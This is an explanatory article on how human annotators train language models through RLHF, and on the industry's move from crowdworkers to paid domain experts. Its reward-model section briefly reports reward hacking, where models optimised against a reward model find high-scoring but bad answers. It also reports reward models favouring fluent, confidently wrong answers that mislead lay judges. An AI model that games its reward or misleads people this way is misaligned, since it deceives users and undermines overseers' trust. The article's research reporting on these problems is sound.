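# The shift from generalist crowdworkers to credentialed experts in AI training data

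## How human judgement trains a language model, and who first supplied it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from large amounts of text. Developers then adjust them using examples, comparisons and scored attempts, a stage called post-training. Much of the material for this stage comes from annotators, people paid to write, compare, grade or correct text. Until about 2023, most annotators were generalist crowdworkers. Developers or their contractors picked them for general ability, didn't require specialist knowledge and often paid them little. Since then, developers have moved much of their spending to domain experts, such as programmers, mathematicians, physicians and lawyers. They hire these experts at far higher hourly rates through a new type of recruiting company called an expert network.

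Two claims accompany the shift to experts. One is that expert labels are worth their price, and the other is that experts can keep human oversight of AI workable on tasks too hard for an ordinary reader to check. Both depend on how human judgements affect a model during training, and on which judgements an ordinary reader could supply.

### How a judgement gets into a model

A language model trained only on bulk text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a Meta model that has had no post-training with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt in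 two sentences that give Bush's name and dates of office.

The standard recipe for getting from the first kind of output to the second comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The recipe begins with demonstrations. An annotator reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model to predict that answer word by word, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this, some from customers and some written by annotators. Demonstrations show the model what an answer should look like but give it no examples of worse answers to avoid.

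For a further 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's annotators made preference comparisons by ranking between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six judgements that one answer is better than another, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

These judgements cover only the answers annotators saw, but training needs scores for millions of others. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number *r* as the score. Its training assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores.

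$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. For each human comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, so the penalty is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant one.

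Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. What the model maximises is the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

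Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after the demonstration stage, and β sets how strongly π is kept close to π₀. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model optimized hard enough against it finds answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one of the reward models and scored its answers with both. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the answers higher than the independent one did.

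Two replies from Lambert's book show how an annotator's taste can shape what a model says to users the annotator never encounters. A user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them they will be fine and should stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one run-through, a couple of main points and some rest. Suppose an annotator picks the second reply while the reward model still scores the two equally. Training then slightly raises the second reply's score relative to the first's. After thousands of similar choices, the reward model scores warm, practical replies above brisk ones even in conversations that no annotator has read, such as one with somebody nervous about a job interview. During reinforcement learning, the language model drafts several replies to that person, the reward model scores the warmer drafts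 higher, and their wording becomes more probable.

Mistakes in the instructions to annotators can also reach the model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this. They had told annotators to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, so annotators may have rewarded hedging, which the reward model then learned.

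A small amount of human work made a large difference. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning run for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, while training GPT-3 took 3,640. Because this stage needed so little computing, much of the difficulty lay in finding people and deciding what to ask them.

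### The first annotators

The first well-known use of human comparisons to train modern neural networks involved software agents, not language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, in Atari games and other settings, and picked the better one. The task required patience but no specialist knowledge.

When researchers applied the method to text, they outsourced the judging, and the judges often disagreed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Two annotators given the same question agreed 38% of the time when the task was to continue a text with a given sentiment, and 46% of the time when it was to summarise. They were choosing among four answers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023),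 so chance alone would give 25%. The survey puts agreement among the researchers themselves at about 60%.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported much higher agreement on choices between two summaries. The researchers gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered questions and sent feedback throughout. Annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. A rate in the seventies was therefore about as good as careful people managed on this task when judging separately, so an annotator who fell short of 100% was not necessarily careless.

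InstructGPT widened the task from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, after a screening that did not test knowledge of any subject. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with a rough pass mark of six on average. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

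The people who passed were well-educated generalists. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, a little over half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's, and none had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Nearly nine in ten agreed that the pay was fair.

The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their work for training. Members of that group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The screening, which aimed mainly to find people good at spotting harmful text, did not produce higher agreement. Because of cost, most comparisons in the training data were judged by only one contractor each, so nobody could see where a second annotator would have disagreed.

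Anthropic selected its annotators differently in the same year. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid per task for small jobs. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers who held the site's "master" qualification, because the general pool did noticeably worse on spot checks. About 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose dialogue was sophisticated and varied. They did not filter on agreement. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well, and that a large, diverse set of opinions would serve about as well as a smaller, carefully validated one. Writing was also quicker to check than judgement. The remaining annotators came from Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to get high-quality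 conversations, though Mechanical Turk workers were much faster.

When Bai and colleagues measured agreement on about 320 examples, they matched their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They called the figure poor, but suspected that the sample was an unlucky draw. It is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures how often annotators agreed with one another. The 77% agreement between annotators and researchers in 2020 is a closer comparison, but it came from a single narrow task with heavy coaching.

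The noisy labels still trained a useful reward model. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the reward model picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while another laboratory had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. Individual errors seem to have averaged out, at least where they didn't all lean the same way. Crowdworkers also preferred the finished model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against making much of this result. It also calls for caution because the judges came from the workforce whose preferences had trained the model.

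### Labelling in Kenya

Workers on much lower pay did another kind of labelling. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, reported that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. According to payslips and other documents Perrigo reviewed, they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

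Sama disputed parts of this. It said that hourly pay was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that the workload was 70 passages per nine-hour shift, not the 150 to 250 that three employees had reported. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

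These workers' labels trained a detector of toxic text, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT and could also use to clean the data for later models. They did not make preference comparisons, but their case still belongs to the generalist period because the work required reading, attention and a sense of what is abusive, and because it shows how widely pay and conditions varied in human data work.

### What laypeople could judge

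Annotators on these projects judged whether an answer helped, whether its tone was right and whether it could do harm. InstructGPT's annotators rated each answer overall from one to seven and recorded whether it had specific faults, such as missing the instruction, denigrating a protected group or giving harmful advice. These yes-or-no checks were a loose precursor of the weighted rubrics that experts now write. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

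An attentive person could answer such questions because most of the evidence was on the page or in everyday life. The largest category of InstructGPT's customer prompts, 46%, asked the model to generate text, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. One illustrative prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Anyone who reads can tell whether the story follows the prompt and whether it is any good. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules, so they aimed to make their tasks as familiar as possible.

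The right annotator depends on what the judgement is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time for, and then the right annotator is whoever best reproduces the designers' choices. OpenAI's test of agreement with its researchers fits this purpose. Annotators may instead represent the public, with some authority to settle how a system behaves, and then a random or representative sample matters more than skill. Or they may supply evidence about a fact. A broad sample is enough if the fact is what a community finds offensive, but if the fact is whether a statement is true, the annotator needs some way of knowing, which general ability may not provide.

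The generalist projects ran into this last case early. OpenAI asked annotators to mark down false statements, but its example was the claim that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison, which most newspaper readers can reject without looking it up. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

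The resulting reward models had a matching weakness. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the second answer. This was the worst failure in the set, and Bai and colleagues note that people had written the bad answer, whereas the reward models had trained only on text from other models. But in all three confident errors they found, the reward models preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

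Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI generally told annotators to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise for, although some annotators used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. Code made up a tiny share of the training data, and InstructGPT's ability to answer questions about it came mostly from generalisation rather than from human judgements of code.

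## Why demand moved to specialists after 2023

Code made up a tiny share of InstructGPT's training data. Within a year of the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI was paying several hundred programmers to write more code. Developers kept using generalists as they moved their spending towards specialists. A developer can spend most of its data budget on physicists and lawyers while thousands of people without specialist knowledge still rate chatbot replies, sometimes through the same vendor. Developers rarely publish what they spend on each group, so outsiders have to infer the change from hiring, layoffs and job adverts.

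### From contract programmers to the end of Mechanical Turk

Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (January 2023) reported an early sign of the change. OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% did ordinary data labelling, and the other 40% were programmers writing examples from which models could learn software engineering. Until then, OpenAI had trained its models on code copied from the repository site GitHub, which shows finished programs but not always the thinking behind them.

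A South American developer described the five-hour unpaid test he took for the job. He had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem before solving it. When he found a bug, he had to explain what was wrong and how to correct it, rather than just fix it. He was a domain expert in that an ordinary annotator could not have done the test, but his expertise was modest. Semafor noted that such contractors typically had no computer science degree or advanced coding knowledge.

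Vendors then shifted their recruiting toward experts. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes this change at Toloka, Turing and Scale AI, the company that had supplied annotators for InstructGPT. Mercor, now one of the best-known expert networks, began in 2023 as a service that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business after many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine.

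The most abrupt change came at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which hires many of its annotators directly and calls them AI tutors. On Friday 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, its largest team, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which cites Business Insider. In the email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company wrote that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". At about the same time it promised to expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. A general shortage of money or work would not explain why xAI cut generalists while recruiting specialists.

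The planned tenfold expansion did not go smoothly. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers and credit analysts in March 2026. By June it had paused hiring of specialists too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The pause complicates the account in which specialists simply replaced generalists, but it is weak evidence of falling demand. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, summarises Bloomberg's sources as saying that the company did not expect the pause to be permanent and that its recruiters could not keep up with the number of applicants.

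Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had found most of its early annotators, closed in two steps. Amazon first announced, in a banner on the service's website, that it would stop taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and that existing users would not be affected. Less than a month after that date, Amazon announced that it would close the whole service. The service closed on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

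Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an unspecified "assessment", so the closure does not show that demand for generalists had ended. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), worker and organiser Krista Pawloski attributes the platform's years-long decline to Amazon's neglect and to rival platforms. She describes insurance and travel companies, not AI developers, scrambling for a replacement. Amazon also stopped taking new customers on 30 July for Ground Truth, its service for managing labelling projects. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, customers could use Mechanical Turk workers, their own staff or an outside vendor. A company that wanted to move from generalists to specialists could have kept Ground Truth and changed the workforce behind it. Amazon seems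 to have been retreating from data labelling altogether.

### Answers that laypeople could not tell apart

A common explanation for the shift is that models became too good for ordinary annotators to judge. Two answers to a tax question may both be fluent and well organised, and only an accountant will see that one is wrong.

This is a serious problem for training because the reward model learns from these choices. If laypeople choose between a correct and an incorrect answer at random, the reward model learns to give both the same score, and training doesn't favor the correct one. If the incorrect answer is slightly better written and 60% of annotators prefer it, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the incorrect answer about 0.4 points higher. This follows from the formula that turns score differences into probabilities, since the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405.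 Buying more comparisons from the same people only gives a more precise estimate of their preference for the wrong answer.

The best evidence that developers met this problem comes from journalism. 凤凰网 reports that people in the industry had begun to worry, more than a year before the investigation appeared, that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical use. The article describes opinions and does not measure the problem. A direct test would have laypeople and specialists judge the same pairs of answers from several generations of models, and check whether the laypeople's accuracy fell as the models improved.

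Lay judgement was also failing well before demand moved, as when broken web links fooled Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. Models could mislead laypeople before they reached expert level. This probably mattered more often once developers wanted models to do financial analysis or legal research as well as write stories, because more of the answers then contained errors that a careful reader couldn't see.

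Even specialists can struggle to write problems that the models can't solve. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS, describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour. This is one man's experience in one subject, but if a professional mathematician misjudges what a model can do, a generalist has little chance of finding the questions on which it still fails.

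### Chatbots as labellers

As models improved at difficult questions, they also became cheap substitutes for people on easy ones. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant, which topic it covered and what position it took on an American law. Some required a choice among fourteen categories.

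Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions for labeling texts. The workers were in the United States and had an approval rate above 90% and the site's "master" qualification, which Anthropic had also required. Judged against labels from three trained political science students, ChatGPT's accuracy was still about 25 percentage points higher on average than the workers'. Two runs of ChatGPT gave a text the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained students and 56% for two Mechanical Turk workers. A ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price.

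The agreement figures make the model look better than it is, since repeating the same mistake counts as agreement. The accuracy figures also leave out every text on which the two students disagreed, which probably removes many of the ambiguous ones. In a sample of tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time on a yes-or-no question about relevance, where random guessing would give 50%. Gilardi and colleagues traced many of the errors to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the instructions gave no examples.

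Similar comparisons soon followed. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, beat crowdworkers on one yes-or-no classification task and matched them on two others. In another, which covered five classification tasks, ChatGPT did best and freely available models also beat Mechanical Turk workers.

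All these tasks involved sorting text into predefined categories. The results give developers good reason to stop buying simple labels from people, but they don't justify starting to pay physicians, because none of the studies asked anyone to judge a difficult medical answer. Gilardi and colleagues were able to set their standard using students with clear instructions and some training, rather than people with credentials.

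Crowdworkers were also using the new tools. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports an experiment from around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, in which 44 Mechanical Turk workers condensed medical abstracts to about 100 words for a dollar per summary. The researchers recorded the workers' keystrokes. They had also trained a detector on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before chatbots were common.

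The detector classed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be a chatbot's work. At a 98% confidence threshold, it classed 15 (33%) as a chatbot's. It classed all five summaries that contained no pasted text as human, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for a chatbot's. However, the sample was small, with a margin of error from 31% to 61% on the higher figure, and summarising is a task that workers can paste straight into a chatbot. The Next Web's account of the Mechanical Turk closure cites the result as showing that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI for their tasks, but the study covered only 44 people doing one task.

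Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger follow-up on Prolific, a rival platform popular with researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a chatbot for the same kind of summary. They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task to see what would discourage chatbot use. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use chatbots and showed them the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the text. The researchers had strong independent evidence against 31 workers, such as an implausibly fast finish or text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using a chatbot.

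The chatbot summaries were better by one measure, keeping about 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords where human summaries kept 31%, but they were also much more alike. A developer paying for human writing could therefore receive competent, uniform text that it could have got more cheaply from a model. If it trained a model on that text, it would unknowingly be training on another model's output.

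The risk that workers will paste questions into a chatbot is a reason to distrust anonymous piecework, but it doesn't by itself favour specialists, who can do the same. A platform could respond by checking who its workers are instead of what they know. Prolific did so, according to Sacra's investment research note *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, which describes it as an alternative to Mechanical Turk with identity checks. Prolific began selling data for AI training in 2023.

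### Tasks with answers to check

The low price of simple labelling does not explain what developers wanted from lawyers and scientists, but the way reinforcement learning scores answers explains much of it. In programming, a verifier, a program that checks answers automatically, can replace the reward model. The language model writes code, and the verifier runs it and rewards it only if the output is correct, however polished the code looks. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

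凤凰网 describes software engineering as the exception to worries about stalled progress, because models could acquire real skill there through repeated trial and error. Unlike code, a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy can't be run to see whether it works, and few other kinds of work have such a test. Developers therefore set out to create tests for these fields, and have paid billions of dollars in total for professionals to write strict, detailed criteria for good work.

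Writing training problems requires expertise more often than choosing between two replies does. The writer has to invent a realistic problem, know the answer and state what any good answer must contain. Mistakes also do more damage, because an annotator's wrong choice between replies is one among tens of thousands, while a wrong answer to a training problem affects every attempt the model makes at it, and the training rewards the wrong answer each time. Reusing problems also helps to justify the cost of experts, because a developer can use a few hours of an expert's work to score thousands of attempts.

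Katya, a pseudonymous worker in 凤凰网's article, did this kind of job for Mercor. She had been a freelance journalist and then moved into content marketing, where AI automated much of the work. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the standards that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Her managers never told her which company's model she was training. The project ended without warning within days of her starting.

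This explanation fits the work that expert networks sell best of the three. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and other companies use the specialists' tasks to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The explanation fits the programmers of 2023 less well. Semafor describes them as explaining and solving problems so that a model could learn from the examples, which is closer to the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT. Demand for these programmers can be explained more simply by OpenAI wanting its models to write better code, since good examples of code have to come from people who can program.

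### A market in two parts

Specialists did not entirely replace generalists, even at Mercor. Katya's second project there was to assess a chatbot's conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, much as InstructGPT's contractors had done. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. General tasks such as reviewing AI search results pay about $50 an hour there, around half the company's average, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic article that draws on New York Times reporting.

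Mercor also still uses the word "generalist," but it asks for credentials that OpenAI did not ask of its contractors in 2022. For a job listed as *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, at $50 to $60 an hour, the company wants current or recent master's study, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two or three years of relevant experience. The work is writing research questions, answers and material for evaluating models, and it doesn't require expertise in a particular subject.

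Some AI training work still pays little. According to Mercor's summary of job-site figures, cited by Dagens PS, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. ZipRecruiter's *60 Prolific Jobs Hiring Near You* includes a post for an AI trainer with advanced Dutch at $14.50 to $17.75. Most people don't speak fluent Dutch, so specialist ability alone does not guarantee specialist pay. Dagens PS also says that some workers on LinkedIn report earning as little as €3 an hour. These individual complaints cannot show how common such pay is, but they cast doubt on the idea that developers now buy only expensive judgement.

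The best available figure on the balance between the two groups comes from Prolific, where experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. This figure covers only one platform, and a headcount is a poor measure of spending. Experts can receive most of the pay even when most workers are generalists. For example, if each expert earned three times a generalist's hourly rate and worked the same hours, the 30% would receive about 56% of the pay.

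The market appears to have split, with specialists replacing generalists in only some parts of it. xAI at least planned to replace generalists with specialists, and chatbots can do much of the simplest classification. Ordinary people kept the work in which developers want to learn their reactions, such as whether a reply feels kind, where a doctorate is little help. Sacra describes Prolific as betting on chatbots for companionship, therapy and teaching, where it thinks personality will matter more than credentials.

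Projects in a field tend to shrink once a model has learned the skill well enough, according to Al Bayan. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said the model needed her less within a few weeks of her first corrections.

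## Knowledge, credentials and the accuracy of a label

An expert network can charge more for a physician's judgement than for a layperson's because its customers expect the physician to be right more often. The word "expert" combines three reasons for expecting this. The physician knows medicine. She also holds a credential, meaning a degree, licence or job history that a vendor accepts as evidence of knowledge. And she may be good at annotating, which requires being patient with long instructions and applying the same standard all day. Her knowledge makes her a domain expert. The credential is only evidence of that knowledge, and her skill at annotation determines how much of it is reflected in her labels.

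### Knowing a subject and labelling it well

People can have subject knowledge, a credential or training in the task without having the other two. OpenAI's contract programmers typically had the knowledge but not the degree. Mercor asks for a credential in its "generalist" advert, but not for knowledge of a particular subject. The students whose labels Gilardi and colleagues used as the standard for sorting tweets had training in the task rather than credentials.

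A credential also gives only a broad idea of what its holder knows, and it can be out of date. The same medical licence covers dermatologists and cardiologists, and a doctorate shows what its holder knew on finishing it. A test like the five-hour one that OpenAI's contract programmers took measures knowledge more directly.

Annotation skill is easy to overlook because it sounds trivial. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) reports that only two of the 24 people recruited to find and classify errors in translations of company texts finished the task. The paper attributes this to the mental effort required and a shortage of qualified evaluators. Low pay or boredom could also explain the dropout rate, so it is weak evidence about ability, but a developer who needs the labels still has too few of them.

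Carelessness can cancel out knowledge completely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who treats some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Their model concerns preferences, but the same arithmetic works for questions with a right answer. If an annotator is careful on a share *c* of the items and is right on a share *a* of those, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c \times a + (1 - c) \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

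A physician who is right 90% of the time on the half of the items they label carefully, and 50% of the time on the rest, is right 70% of the time overall. A layperson who is always careful and right 70% of the time is just as accurate, and probably costs much less. Liu and colleagues say that exhaustion and lack of expertise are common causes of bad labels, and cite work that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

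The usual safeguard is to have an expert inspect a sample of each annotator's work. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This catches people who answer at random, since they will often contradict their earlier answers, but it doesn't catch people who make the same mistake every time.

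### What the label is meant to be

Even a careful and knowledgeable annotator can be the wrong person to ask. Labels for a single answer can serve all three of the purposes that Coyne separates: extending the designers' preferences, supplying evidence and representing the public. For example, when a chatbot replies to a tenant who has received an eviction notice, a housing lawyer should judge whether it gives the correct notice period, because that is a question of fact and the label serves as evidence. A varied sample of tenants is better placed than a lawyer to judge whether tenants would find the reply cold. The company may also want its chatbot to sound formal, and the best annotator for that is someone who understands the company's taste.

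A harder question is whether the chatbot should give legal advice at all to somebody who may lose their home. Reasonable people disagree about that, and no fact settles it. Coyne thinks developers may either decide such questions themselves or hand them to a random or representative selection of the public whose authority they have accepted. A lone annotator has no standing to decide them. Fifty lawyers could explain the risks of bad legal advice to the developer, but their licences would not entitle them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

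The purpose of a label also determines how a developer should check it. If two annotators disagree about the correct dose of a drug, at least one of them is wrong, so low agreement is a warning and a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle it. But two annotators who disagree about whether a song lyric is offensive may both be reporting their community's view accurately. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage on each side in such cases, because a majority vote would erase the division the developer set out to measure. Removing annotators who disagree with the developer also defeats the purpose of asking them if they are meant to represent the public.

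OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whether to apply company policy, their own knowledge or public opinion. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement rates in this field. He proposes splitting each judgement into separate qualities and collecting labels for each from suitable people. Training eventually needs a single score, however, so somebody must decide how to weigh a cold tone against a correct notice period. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal does not settle this.

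Another problem with sampling opinions is that the people sampled may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They also reanalysed two datasets of ratings of AI answers. When they dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

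This shows that careless or empty answers do not average out. It doesn't prove that the remaining verdicts are better, since dropping annotators also changes whose views the sample contains. Consistency is not a complete test either. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. Hiring people with doctorates would not resolve that difference, but clearer instructions might.

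### Ten cheap labels or one expert

When a label is evidence of the right answer, a developer can try to replace one expensive judgement with several cheap ones. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with five language tasks that already had expert labels. They paid for ten workers' answers to each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

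In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated each from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings followed the experts' by calculating a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the six emotions, a single worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, while a single expert's had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts. Averaging ten workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.67.

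On average, it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, at 0.69 against the expert's 0.71. The experts agreed with one another most about fear and much less about anger and surprise, at about 0.46, so an individual expert was easier to match on those two emotions.

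Another task asked which kind of president a text was about: the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the American president. The majority of workers disagreed with the experts' answer key on one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one. That sentence was about an Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya, and the key labelled him the head of a company. Recognizing the expert's mistake takes no special knowledge, but nobody had caught it until the ten workers read the sentence.

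Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn, so their results are little evidence of how well non-experts would label questions about tax law. On the task closest to reasoning, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the combined labels of ten workers were 89.7% accurate. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of examples in different parts of that dataset. Averaging seems to have closed most of the gap between workers and experts on questions that any careful reader could answer.

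### When voting helps and when it hurts

A simple calculation explains why extra votes helped these workers. Suppose that five judges choose between two answers, one right and one wrong, and each judge is right with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

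With *p* at 60%, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. With *p* at 45%, the total is 41%, so the majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. As the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if *p* is above 50% and 0% if *p* is below it. This is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

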